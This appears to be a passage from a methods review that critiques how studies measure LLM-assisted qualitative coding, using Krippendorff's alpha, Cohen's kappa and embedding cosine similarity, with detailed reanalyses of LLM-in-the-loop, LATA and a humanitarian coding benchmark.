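In the interface study, 20 people used a chatbot and a dashboard to answer questions about a simulated factory, and then compared the two in interviews. The researcher wrote a first codebook, and GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 applied it to the interviews and suggested new codes. The researcher reviewed the suggestions, revised the codebook and fixed the excerpt boundaries, and the models then coded everything again. After a first reliability check, the team reviewed the code definitions and coding decisions again before calculating the final alphas.

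| | GPT 5.2 | Claude 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.802 | 0.764 | 0.718 |
| GPT 5.2 | | 0.726 | 0.699 |
| Claude 4.5 | | | 0.710 |

Krippendorff's alpha across all four coders was 0.738. GPT 5.2's lead over Gemini 3 in agreement with the researcher is fairly small, and the study gives no confidence intervals.

The models agreed less with one another (0.71 on average) than with the researcher (0.76). If they had interpreted the interviews in a common way that the researcher missed, we would expect them to agree more with one another. The researcher may have been the most consistent coder, but the review after the first check could also have moved the researcher's coding closer to the models'.

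In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to the agreement measures in a program for qualitative coding, Krippendorff warns about steps of this kind. When coders discuss how to interpret the instructions, or settle doubtful cases by consensus, agreement rises without showing that other people could reproduce the coding from the written codebook. The models in the interface study coded independently, which protects against part of this problem. However, the team revised the codebook on the same interviews that it used for the final alpha, so some definitions may fit those excerpts better than they would fit new ones. Revising a codebook is good practice and may have improved the coding, but the team would have to apply the final codebook to new interviews to find out by how much.

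The researcher also removed a source of disagreement by selecting the relevant passages in advance, so the models only had to decide which codes applied to them. The alpha of 0.738 therefore does not measure whether a model would find the same passages in a full transcript. Krippendorff uses a separate coefficient for agreement on which stretches of text are relevant, and a team that plans to give a model whole transcripts would need that figure as well.

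### Several coders and missing codes

Cohen's kappa compares two coders at a time, so the interface study would have needed six kappa values and some way of combining them. Alpha gives a single value for all four coders, and Hayes and Krippendorff point out that adding coders does not in itself make a high value harder to reach. The coders do not have to be people, since Krippendorff lists measuring instruments among the things alpha can compare. However, a single value can hide a coder that agrees poorly with the others. In the interface study, alpha is almost exactly the average of the six pairwise values, so readers need the table to see that Gemini 3 lowered it.

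Marston and colleagues chose alpha partly because it allows missing codes. They counted blank answers and answers that named more than one category as invalid, and therefore missing. A missing code has little effect when there are several coders. In the newspaper example, five people gave only 159 of 200 possible ratings, and alpha could still use every article that at least two of them had rated. But the benchmark compares one model with one standard, so a missing code removes the whole transcript from the calculation.

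Leaving invalid answers out of alpha can make a model look better than it is. With high reasoning, o4-mini matched the standard 82.0% of the time and gave invalid answers 7.2% of the time, while GPT-5.4 matched it 87.0% of the time and gave no invalid answers. Yet o4-mini has the higher alpha, 0.888 against 0.852. Without its invalid answers, o4-mini's match rate rises to 88%. A model probably names two categories most often when a speaker has two pressing needs, so the missing transcripts may be some of the hardest. Researchers should report the share of invalid answers beside alpha. They could also treat "invalid" as a separate code, which would make every invalid answer a disagreement.

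### Where the cut-offs come from

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 rule to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis that correlations between two coded variables tend to be insignificant when the coding has a reliability below 0.8. An interview study that builds themes and calculates no correlations has little reason to adopt that number. Krippendorff proposed the lower limit of 0.667 very cautiously, and he later called even 0.800 a fairly low standard.

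The remark about correlations also assumed that coders disagree at random. Reidsma and Carletta compared random and systematic coding errors by training a classifier on simulated data. Random errors did little harm, even when kappa was low. When the simulated coder overused one label, the classifier learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy could be misleadingly high even with a kappa above 0.8. The models that coded discrimination as a need for medical treatment also made systematic errors, so they would still undercount discrimination if given more transcripts.

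The scale that labels 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. It runs from "poor" (below zero) through "slight", "fair" (0.21 to 0.40) and "moderate" to "almost perfect" (above 0.80). Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. They made them to discuss one example, in which two neurologists used patients' records to judge how likely each patient was to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of patients in Winnipeg and 48% in New Orleans, which correspond to kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, or "fair" agreement.

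The same result can look stronger under one convention than the other. The interface study's alpha of 0.738 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but supports only tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's limits. The result also depends on the choice of coders, since the team could have reported 0.802 and passed Krippendorff's higher limit if it had used only GPT 5.2. In the humanitarian benchmark, the lowest "reliable" alpha (0.807) and the highest "tentative" one (0.786) are only about three transcripts apart.

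A minimum is still useful if researchers choose it before seeing the result and base it on how they will use the codes. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* says that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. The interface study accepted 0.738 because its analysis was exploratory, which seems reasonable when a researcher has read every excerpt. An aid agency deciding where to send protection staff should require a higher value and check the codes for safety and discrimination separately.

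### Agreement with a standard and between coders

Both studies apply Krippendorff's cut-offs, but one alpha measures replicability and the other measures accuracy. Krippendorff defines replicability as agreement between independent coders who follow the same instructions, and accuracy as agreement with a trusted standard. The interface study measured replicability because none of its four coders served as the standard, so a disagreement could be any coder's mistake or a fault in the codebook. Marston and colleagues compared the model's codes with experts' codes. This measures accuracy if the experts' codes can be trusted as the standard, and every disagreement then counts as the model's error.

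The calculation is the same in both cases, because alpha treats the standard as another coder, so it can't show whether a model misses a code or overuses it. Researchers who have a standard can report each kind of error directly. For "inclusivity", they could give the share of transcripts with that code in the standard that the model also coded that way, and the share of transcripts given that code by the model that also have it in the standard.

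The distinction also affects the claim by Marston and colleagues that several models are about as reliable as experienced human coders. The humans' alpha of 0.938 measures agreement between two people, while the best model's 0.922 measures its agreement with a standard built from those people's codes. If the lead researcher sided with one of the two coders in each of the eight disputes, the coders differed from the standard on an average of four transcripts each, for an alpha of about 0.97, while the best model differed on about ten. That comparison favours the humans, because their own codes became the standard for the other 142 transcripts. A fairer test would compare the models with a third experienced coder who had no part in making the standard.

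## Two open-ended surveys: similar codebooks, different coding

In *LLM-in-the-loop* (Dai, Xiong and Ku, 2023), a person and GPT-3.5 negotiated a codebook for each of two surveys and then applied it. To test the codebooks, a third coder who had taken no part in writing them applied them too. By cosine similarity, the codebooks were close to those of the surveys' original researchers, but the third coder applied them quite differently from the pair who wrote them. GPT-3.5 was much weaker than the models in the humanitarian benchmark, so the study is a poor guide to how well LLMs code now. It is still useful because it reports both cosine similarity and agreement between coders for the same codebooks.

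### Negotiating the codebooks

The human coder read the responses and wrote four to eight worked examples. Each example quoted a response, explained what the quotation referred to and named a code. For instance, the coder gave the code "Memories" to a response about a song that reminded someone of singing with friends on a summer vacation. GPT-3.5 followed these examples to propose codes for the other responses, then grouped similar codes under themes. The human edited the result and gave reasons for each change, and the model listed the changes it agreed and disagreed with. They repeated this until the human was satisfied and the model listed no more disagreements.

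Dai and colleagues used 35 answers to the question "What's the first thing that comes into your mind about this track?" from a survey about the music people keep on their own devices. The other survey asked staff and students at George Washington University how they manage their passwords. GPT-3.5 could not process all of its 280 answers at once, so the codebook came from a random 100. The coders then applied it to 40 answers, 20 from those 100 ("seen") and 20 from the rest ("unseen").

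| Cohen's kappa | Music | Passwords, seen | Passwords, unseen | Passwords, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and model | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Third coder and model | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Third coder and human | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

The original researchers had reached kappas of 0.66 on music and 0.77 on passwords with their own codebooks. Dai and colleagues conclude that a person working with GPT-3.5 can do as well as two people, but that conclusion depends on the top row, where the two coders had already discussed the codes, the practice Krippendorff warns about. The model had also seen the human's worked examples. The lower rows are the better test because the third coder had only the codebook.

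The third coder's results were lower on the unseen passwords than on the seen ones. With 20 responses in each group, that difference could easily be chance. The gap between 0.82 and 0.38 on the same unseen responses is much harder to attribute to chance.

However, the comparison with the original researchers is somewhat unfair to the third coder, who had only one attempt. The researchers who ran the password survey discussed their disagreements and coded again whenever kappa fell below 0.7, which took 1.5 extra rounds on average. Dai and colleagues suggest adding a similar discussion to their method.

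### Why the third coder disagreed

Dai and colleagues went through the responses that the three coders had coded differently and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | What happened | Music | Passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Coders chose different codes under the same theme | 5 | 9 |
| Granularity | The human and the model coded in finer detail than the third coder | 8 | 7 |
| Distinction | Coders chose different codes for other reasons | 9 | 14 |
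| Total | | 22 | 30 |

The password codebook had the codes "Digital Notes" and "Notes", both under the theme "Written Records and Notes". A coder could reasonably assign either to a participant who kept passwords in a notes tab on a phone. This ambiguity is a fault in the codebook that a clearer definition would fix.

The coders differed in granularity on a response from a participant who liked a song because it was sweet and good to fall asleep to. The human and the model coded the response as "Positive", "Relaxing" and "sleep-inducing", while the third coder left out "Positive". The codebook apparently did not make clear how many codes to apply.

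Distinction, which covers everything else, was the largest group in both surveys. The third coder said it was sometimes hard to find any code that fitted a response. Dai and colleagues suggest that the coders differed in how well they knew the responses and the codebook.

The totals imply that all three coders agreed completely on only 13 of the 35 music responses and 10 of the 40 password responses. That is too few for the music kappas to have been calculated on whole responses. If they had been, the kappa of 0.87 between the human and the model would mean those two differed on at most four of the 35. The third coder would then have differed from both on at least 18, which is too many for a kappa of 0.62 with the human. Dai and colleagues probably counted each code as a separate decision, but they do not explain how they handled responses with several codes.

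To see how much ambiguity mattered, they recalculated kappa by theme, so that "Notes" and "Digital Notes" counted as agreement. On all 40 password responses, the third coder's kappa with the model rose from 0.47 to 0.62, and kappa with the human rose from 0.43 to 0.62. On music, the third coder's kappa with the human rose from 0.62 to 0.72, but kappa with the model rose only from 0.54 to 0.56.

Merging codes never lowers percent agreement, but it also raises the agreement expected by chance. Kappa would have stayed about the same if the coders' disagreements had been spread randomly across the codebook, so the password disagreements must have been concentrated within themes. A researcher could reasonably rely on the higher theme-level figures to report only how many people write their passwords down, but not to compare paper notes with phone notes. Even by theme, agreement on the unseen passwords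 was only 0.50 with the model and 0.54 with the human.

### Cosine similarity as a defence of the codebooks

Dai and colleagues also compared their codes with those of the original researchers. They embedded both sets with text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, and found cosine similarities of 0.8864 for the music survey and 0.8895 for the password survey. They return to these figures at the end of the error analysis, where they argue that thematic analysis is inherently subjective and that bias is not necessarily a drawback. They write that their codebooks, even if biased, capture the meaning of the data and are highly similar to the originals.

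It is reasonable to compare the codebooks to check whether the new ones cover the topics that other researchers found in the same survey. Kappa cannot measure this, because two coders could agree perfectly on a codebook that left out half of what participants talked about. If the new codes for passwords resemble the original ones, that is some evidence that GPT-3.5 and its human partner did not miss the main ways people manage passwords.

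However, the third coder disagreed about where one code ends and another begins, and a codebook can cover every original topic without settling this. "Notes" and "Digital Notes" would probably both score well against an original code about writing passwords down, so the overlap that lowered kappa would leave the cosine similarity high.

Dai and colleagues treat high agreement as a sign that a codebook is clear, and they present their main result, the 0.87, as evidence for their method. But if low agreement with a third coder only reflects the subjectivity of thematic analysis, high agreement between the first two coders is weaker evidence too.

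The cosine similarity may be rather insensitive even as a measure of coverage. Dai and colleagues report recall of 0.72 for music and 0.87 for passwords. They do not explain how they decided that two codes matched, but recall normally means the share of the original codes found in the new codebook. If so, the music codebook lacked more than a quarter of the original codes and the password codebook about an eighth, yet the cosines differ by only 0.003. Some of the missing music codes may have come from parts of the survey that Dai and colleagues did not use, since the original researchers had combined the answers to four questions.

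### What unrelated texts score

Whether a cosine similarity of 0.89 is high (the maximum is 1) depends on how unrelated texts score with the same model, and Dai and colleagues do not report that baseline. Users of ada-002 have measured it informally in two threads on OpenAI's developer forum, *Some questions about text-embedding-ada-002's embedding* and *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*.

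| Texts compared with ada-002 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A sentence about a recession and a sentence about tulips | 0.70 |
| "I need to solve the problem with money" and "Anything you would like to share?" | 0.75 |
| "cat" and "rock climbing" | 0.79 |
| "dog" and "quantum" | 0.83 |
| "Star Wars" and "space opera" | 0.89 |
| "dog" and "cat" | 0.92 |

One user embedded 80,000 short texts, picked some at random and searched for the text least similar to each. The cosine similarity hardly ever fell below about 0.7. As a rule of thumb, the user treated texts scoring below 0.8 as unrelated, those above 0.9 as related, and the range between as a grey zone. Both of Dai and colleagues' results fall in the grey zone.

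These tests are casual but easy to repeat, and published results are consistent with them. *The Chronicles of RAG* (2024), a study of document search, used ada-002 to compare questions with passages. The scores for matching and non-matching pairs overlapped significantly.

The baseline seems to be higher for short texts, and codes are usually only a few words long. The blog post *Embeddings similarity threshold* reports an average similarity of about 0.85 among "apple", "orange", "Facebook", "Jamaica" and "Australia" with ada-002. OpenAI's newer text-embedding-3 models average about 0.43 on the same words. OpenAI's *text-embedding-ada-002* page now calls ada-002 an older model, and comparing the same codebooks with a newer one would probably give a much lower figure. If unrelated labels score between 0.80 and 0.85 with ada-002, a result of 0.89 is between a quarter and a half of the way from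 unrelated to identical.

Even this comparison may overstate the similarity between the codebooks, because Dai and colleagues do not say which pairs of codes they compared. If they matched each new code with the most similar original one, the baseline would be even higher, since the best of twenty unrelated matches scores above the average one. The codes also come from surveys on the same topic, so two password codes could score well merely because both are about passwords.

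Dai and colleagues could have checked this with the codebooks they already had. Comparing their music codebook with the original password codebook would give a baseline cosine similarity for unrelated codebooks. Pairing each of their password codes with a non-matching code from the original password codebook would show how much of the similarity comes from the shared topic.

*Consistency evaluation protocol* (2026), a method for testing whether an LLM repeats its answers, includes a simple check of this kind. Identical passages scored 1.000, a paraphrase 0.713 and unrelated passages 0.065. A score of about 0.7 therefore indicates a paraphrase with that embedding model, but with ada-002 the sentences about a recession and tulips also score that high.

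### Embeddings in a narrow cone

Unrelated texts have high cosine similarity when a model's vectors all point in roughly the same direction. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured this in early language models by averaging the cosine similarity between randomly chosen words.

A simple model shows how the cone affects the score. Suppose a share b of every vector's squared length lies along one direction common to all texts, and the rest depends on the particular text. If r is the cosine similarity of the remaining parts, then

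cos(**u**, **v**) = b + (1 − b)r

Two texts with nothing else in common have r = 0, so their score is b. If b = 0.8, a score of 0.89 means that r is only 0.45. Real embeddings are more complicated, but the formula shows why scores may never fall in the lower part of the scale.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, found that the average cosine similarity between random pairs of texts ranged from 0.016 to 0.996 across 19 models. GPT-2, an old language model not designed for comparing texts, had the highest average, but even E5-large, which was designed for that purpose, averaged 0.696.

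A shared topic has much the same effect as a shared direction. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) divide an embedding into a part that reflects what the researcher wants to measure and a part that reflects everything else, such as topic and style. When the second part is much larger, a high cosine similarity mostly means the texts are about the same thing. They warn against treating the score as a measure of a social concept without testing whether it tracks that concept.

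The baseline can also vary between words. *Taken by Surprise* (Bachlechner, Martone and Schillo, 2023) used a different embedding model and found that "dog" had a cosine similarity of 0.850 with "potato" and 0.849 with "Alsatian", a breed of dog. The average similarity across the dictionary was 0.805 for "potato" and only 0.770 for "Alsatian", so the score for "Alsatian" was much further above its baseline.

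Cosine similarity can still be useful, because a high baseline need not change the order of the scores. Tacheny (2026) compared six embedding models with people's ratings of sentence pairs in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* All six ranked the pairs much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. However, the pairs that one model scored at about 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 out of 1, while those that another model scored at about 0.8 averaged 0.19.

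*Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) tested relative judgments directly by asking people which of two pairs of descriptions was more similar. OpenAI's Ada embeddings matched their answers 83.6% of the time. The test was lenient because it counted "equally similar" as a match whenever the two cosines were within 0.1 of each other, which is about a third of ada-002's normal range, if that was the model. Still, the result supports using cosine similarity to judge which of two codebooks is closer to the original. Dai and colleagues had only one new codebook per survey, so they could not make this comparison.

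### Are the scores arbitrary?

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a more basic objection by showing that, for some models, the cosine similarity of two items is not a fixed quantity. Their examples are recommendation models, which learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

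Two films with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If we multiply the first number in every film's vector by 3 and divide the first number in every user's vector by 3, the dot product of any user with any film stays the same, so the recommendations do not change. But the two films' vectors are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity is 0.8.

Whether this matters depends on how developers train the model. Under one common training method, both versions are equally good solutions, so the cosine similarity depends on which one the software produces. Steck and colleagues derive an extreme case in which the cosine between any two different items is 0. Another common method has only one solution (apart from rotations, which don't change cosines), but Steck and colleagues leave open whether its cosines match people's sense of similarity.

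Steck and colleagues prove this only for linear models, but they expect similar or larger problems in deep models, including those that embed text. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from how the models are trained. If every film's vector must have length 1 throughout training, the model cannot stretch one dimension, because that would change some of the lengths, at least when there are enough different films. Many text embedding models are trained this way. Bouhsine accepts the criticism for models trained on unrestricted dot products, and adds that rescaling their vectors to length 1 afterwards does not fix them. Steck and colleagues also list training on cosine similarity as a remedy, so the two papers partly agree.

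It is unclear which case applies to ada-002. *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation* (2023) notes that little is publicly known about its architecture, training data or objective. The forum users' results rank related texts above unrelated ones fairly sensibly, which would be surprising if the scores were arbitrary. The missing baseline is a more serious problem for Dai and colleagues' figures. Better training would not necessarily remove the need for one, since E5-large was trained on a cosine-based objective and still has a baseline of about 0.7.

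### Negation and opposites

A baseline also can't show whether two texts agree. "Trusts password managers" and "does not trust password managers" are about the same topic, and many embedding models give such pairs a high score. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to models learning to represent words by the contexts in which they appear, which are similar for a statement and its negation. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) points out that opposites such as "hot" and "cold" also share a subject, temperature.

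The effect can be large enough for a contradiction to score higher than an agreement. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence says that funding may be available for a grants programme. It scored 0.96 with a version that changed two words but kept the meaning, and 0.98 with a version that said the funding may not be available. In *Interpretable multimodal reasoning for robo-advisory* (2026), the sentence "I attended a meeting at the office this morning" scored 0.47 with a paraphrase about an early business discussion and 0.63 with a sentence about having breakfast at the office.

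Single examples like these do not show how often the problem occurs. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that older language models averaged 33.3% on a benchmark of negations and antonyms, the same as random guessing. Newer general-purpose embedding models averaged 58.6%, with larger ones scoring higher. *Sentence Smith* (2025), which edits sentences in controlled ways, also finds many models moderately robust to reversed meanings, although negations and antonyms were harder for them than the replacement of a word with a more general one.

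Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated the effects of meaning and wording. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but rewrite most of it when they paraphrase. An instruction to withhold a study drug and one to administer it had a similarity score of 0.96. Reversals of this kind nearly always scored higher than heavily reworded paraphrases.

Frias then compared reversals with paraphrases that kept just as many of the original words. The two best of nine model configurations scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons, where chance would be 50%. The best embeddings can therefore detect a reversal, but differences in wording can easily hide it. The test used only ten pairs of each kind per task. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) similarly finds that specific activations inside language models carry information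 about synonyms and antonyms that the overall cosine similarity does not reflect.

High cosine similarity between opposite codes does limited harm when researchers are checking coverage, as Dai and colleagues were. A codebook with a code for people who reuse passwords does cover the topic of an original code for people who never reuse them. But if a researcher takes high similarity to mean that two codes are equivalent and merges these two, opposite answers will be counted as the same. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) gives the same warning about "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" in medical reports. Before trusting a similarity cutoff, a researcher can embed a few pairs of opposite codes from the project and check whether they score below it.

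## Interviews with social media researchers: kappa and cosine theme by theme

*LATA* (Wang, Erqsous and colleagues, 2025), short for LLM-assisted thematic analysis, reports both Cohen's kappa and cosine similarity for the same eight themes, so readers can check whether the two rise and fall together. The abstract gives only the cosine similarity, "up to 0.76". The mean kappa, reported later in the paper, is 0.72 or 0.10 depending on which excerpts are counted.

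Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current model would code the same interviews, but the team's problems with measuring agreement do not depend on the model.

### Fourteen interviews and ten themes

In the summer of 2023, Wang and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers about collecting and analysing social media data. The participants' projects included a study of Russian Twitter bots and one of restaurant reviews on a delivery site. Two people coded every interview and settled disagreements in discussion with the rest of the team. They ended with 51 codes under 13 themes.

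GPT-4 did open coding on the same interviews. It could take in only about 6,000 words at a time, so it coded each interview separately and produced near-duplicates such as "Data Source" and "Data Sources". It was prompted to give 10 to 20 codes per interview, with the original excerpts for each code. It then grouped 45 of its 54 codes under ten themes and wrote a summary of up to 100 words for each theme. Wang and colleagues judged that eight of these themes matched themes in the human analysis.

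The LATA team refined each prompt on these interviews until the response was acceptable, so the same prompts may do somewhat worse on new interviews. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* calls its own agreement values "developmental rather than confirmatory" because its team evaluated prompts on a few test transcripts, and that description fits LATA's values too.

### Aligning excerpts by hand

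Kappa requires both coders to judge the same excerpts, but the humans and GPT-4 had each chosen their own. GPT-4's excerpts were usually shorter, and it sometimes picked the same sentence more than once. Wang and colleagues aligned all excerpts that shared any sentences or words. They dropped four excerpts that only GPT-4 had chosen, because these hardly affected the overall interpretation. This left 111 excerpts that both had chosen and 131 that only the humans had.

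Aligning excerpts after coding can create both false agreement and false disagreement. Suppose a human excerpt covers how a participant downloaded tweets and then cleaned them, and GPT-4 selected only the part about cleaning. If the human coded the excerpt for collection and GPT-4 coded its part for cleaning, the pair counts as a disagreement, though each code may be right for the text it was meant to describe.

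*Reliability in Coding Open-Ended Data* calls the choice of units a fundamental problem for agreement on free-flowing text, since "respondents do not speak in text units". Campbell, Quincy and colleagues (2013), in *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews*, propose standardising the units of text before improving the coding scheme. Wang and colleagues could not easily do this, because part of GPT-4's task was to choose the excerpts.

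They also give no kappa for the two human coders, who resolved their disagreements by discussion, so we can't tell whether a low kappa for GPT-4 on a theme reflects a weakness of the model or a theme that people would also find hard to apply. Parkington, Teferra and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research*, do report agreement between people, but their abstract is easy to misread. It mentions a kappa of 0.84 in a sentence about the excerpts GPT-4o identified. According to the methods section, the 0.84 is the agreement between two human coders.

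### Excerpts that the model missed

Wang and colleagues calculated kappa separately for each of the eight matched themes, treating each theme as a yes-or-no decision. On the 111 excerpts that both GPT-4 and the humans had chosen, mean kappa was 0.72 and mean percent agreement was 93%. These figures measure agreement on which theme each excerpt belonged to, but not success at the harder task of finding the excerpts. GPT-4 missed more than half of the excerpts the humans chose, and the kappa calculation excluded those.

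On all 242 excerpts, mean kappa was 0.10 and mean agreement was 44%. These figures are too low. For the theme Data Analysis, 92.79% agreement on 111 excerpts and 42.56% agreement on 242 excerpts both equal 103 agreements. The number of agreements is the same in both datasets for all eight themes. The 131 excerpts that GPT-4 missed must therefore count as disagreements on every theme, even those the humans hadn't applied either.

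This may have happened because Wang and colleagues used ReCal, an online calculator that rejects files with blank cells, so users must fill in the missing value or delete the line. Deleting the lines for the 131 excerpts would give the dataset of 111, while filling the blanks with a number that stood for neither yes nor no would give the results for 242. ReCal's help page suggests deletion mainly when few cases are incomplete, but here more than half were.

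GPT-4 applied no theme to excerpts it didn't select, so the natural value for those blanks is "no". The third row below gives an estimate of kappa with the blanks filled in this way, based on the number of excerpts the humans placed under each matching theme.

| Treatment of the 131 missed excerpts | Ethical Considerations | Data Analysis | Mean of eight themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
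| Disagreement on every theme | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Theme not applied by GPT-4 | about 0.8 | about 0.3 | about 0.5 |

The humans placed 17 excerpts under ethics, and the published kappas imply that GPT-4 found about 12 of them. It did much worse on Data Analysis. The humans placed 39 excerpts under the two corresponding themes, and GPT-4 applied its theme to only 12 of those. A researcher who relied on the kappa of 0.71 would not know that the model had missed more than two thirds of the relevant excerpts.

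The prompt may have caused some of the omissions. GPT-4 was asked for 10 to 20 codes per interview and returned 176 excerpts from 14 interviews, or about 13 per interview. It seems to have looked for roughly one example of each code. Asking for every relevant passage might have produced many more excerpts.

Statisticians have developed other ways to deal with missing ratings. *Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data* (De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2019) compares three versions of kappa, both when ratings are missing completely at random and when they are not. LATA's excerpts are not missing at random. Wang and colleagues say that GPT-4 was especially likely to overlook passages from two unrecorded interviews, for which it had only notes. More importantly, a passage that the model overlooks is a coding result, so a method for filling gaps in the data would treat the model's mistakes as missing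 data.

### Agreement on what to select

Researchers can also measure agreement on which excerpts to select. The humans and GPT-4 chose 111 of the same excerpts, while the humans chose another 131 and GPT-4 another 4. Positive agreement is therefore 2 × 111/(242 + 115), or 0.62.

Kappa for the selection would also require the number of passages that neither side chose, which depends on how someone divides the rest of the transcripts. If each excerpt counts as one unit and the transcripts contain 500 units, kappa is 0.45. With 2,000 units, the same selections give a kappa of 0.59.

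The same coding can look much better when it is compared by whole interview instead of by a smaller unit. The human coders found material on ethics in 12 interviews and GPT-4 found it in 11. Both found material on data collection in all 14. The 11 interviews need not be among the 12, but GPT-4 evidently noticed these topics in most of the interviews where the human coders did. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to report how many participants raised a topic, but it isn't enough for one who wants to read everything they said about it.

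*Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026) uses whole transcripts in this way. It applies an LLM tool to interviews about data curation with social media researchers, qualitative researchers and data curators. For three codes in 23 transcripts, mention counts matched exactly in 83% to 87% of transcripts and differed by one in the rest. Comparing counts avoids the need to align excerpts, but two coders who each count three mentions of consent may have found them in different places.

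### The two measures side by side

Wang and colleagues calculated cosine similarity between GPT-4's summary of each theme and the human analysis of the matching theme. They used two small embedding models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 ("all-MiniLM" below) and paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2 ("paraphrase-MiniLM").

| Theme | Kappa, 111 excerpts | Kappa, 242 excerpts | Cosine, all-MiniLM | Cosine, paraphrase-MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
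| Data Analysis | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.549 | 0.702 |
| Data Collection | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.756 | 0.656 |
| Data Management | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.723 | 0.716 |
| Data Quality | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.585 | 0.727 |
| Data Usage | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.679 | 0.678 |
| Ethical Considerations | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.707 | 0.684 |
| Project Management | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.592 | 0.621 |
| Research Context | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.447 | 0.578 |
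| Mean | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.630 | 0.670 |

Research Context has a kappa of 0.88 but the lowest cosine similarity under both embedding models. It covers participants' roles, fields and research questions, which are easy to recognise in an interview, and the human and GPT-4 coding differed on only three of the 111 excerpts. Both summaries fairly describe a varied group, but they have few details in common. The human analysis describes projects on Twitter bots, restaurant reviews, COVID-19 and teenage girls' body image, while GPT-4's summary mentions a participant who supports other people's data collection, one who studies stock prices and one who combines economics with statistics.

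Data Collection shows the opposite pattern, with the highest cosine similarity under all-MiniLM (0.756) but a kappa of only 0.44. Both summaries discuss APIs (interfaces that let programs request data from a platform), scraping and other ways of obtaining data. The kappa is probably low largely because GPT-4 included the difficulties of collecting data in this theme, while the humans had a separate theme for them, which Wang and colleagues matched to GPT-4's Project Management.

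Suppose a participant complains about Twitter's API. GPT-4 would place the excerpt under Data Collection, while the human coding would count as Project Management, so this one excerpt would add a disagreement to both themes. These two themes have the lowest kappas in the table, with 19 and 23 disagreements, far more than the others. The cosine similarity for Data Collection is unaffected, because Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4's summary with the human section on collection methods alone.

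### Correlations across eight themes

Wang and colleagues do not correlate kappa with cosine similarity, but the correlations can be calculated from their tables. Across the eight themes, kappa on the 111 excerpts correlates with cosine similarity at about −0.22 under all-MiniLM and about +0.27 under paraphrase-MiniLM. The two sets of cosine similarities correlate at about 0.48.

Eight themes are too few to show whether the measures are related. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.22 runs from roughly −0.80 to 0.57, and the one for +0.27 from roughly −0.54 to 0.82. These results are consistent with a strong relationship between kappa and cosine similarity in either direction, or with none. Even the interval for the correlation between the two embedding models includes zero.

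A single theme can also change the results considerably:

| Correlation | All eight themes | Without Research Context |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa and all-MiniLM cosine | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| Kappa and paraphrase-MiniLM cosine | +0.27 | +0.75 |
| The two cosines | +0.48 | −0.10 |

The 0.75 comes from only seven points, after removing the one that fitted worst, and its confidence interval still just includes zero. There is no good reason to exclude Research Context, one of the themes on which the humans and GPT-4 agreed best. The themes are also not independent observations, since one misplaced excerpt can lower kappa for two of them.

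The themes Research Context and Data Collection at least show that kappa and cosine similarity can diverge in real interviews as well as in constructed data.

### Two embedding models, two rankings

The choice of embedding model affects which themes appear to match best. Data Collection has the highest cosine similarity of the eight themes under all-MiniLM but the third lowest under paraphrase-MiniLM. Data Quality moves from third lowest under all-MiniLM to highest under paraphrase-MiniLM. The two models put 12 of the 28 pairs of themes in opposite orders.

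That is a much higher rate than Tacheny found when comparing six embedding models, including all-MiniLM, on a standard set of sentence pairs. Any two of those models disagreed about the order in 8% to 15% of comparisons. The sentence pairs ranged from unrelated to nearly identical, so most comparisons were easy. LATA's eight pairs of summaries all match fairly well and come from one set of interviews. Their scores under paraphrase-MiniLM span only 0.15, so small differences between models can easily change the order.

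Text length may be one such peculiarity. In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, a maintainer tells luciancap001 that all-MiniLM works best if it cuts off texts after 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The Sentence Transformers settings for a model based on paraphrase-MiniLM set the limit at 128. The human section on data collection methods is about 150 words long. If Wang and colleagues embedded it as printed and used the default limits, paraphrase-MiniLM cut off the end of the section, while all-MiniLM probably processed all of it.

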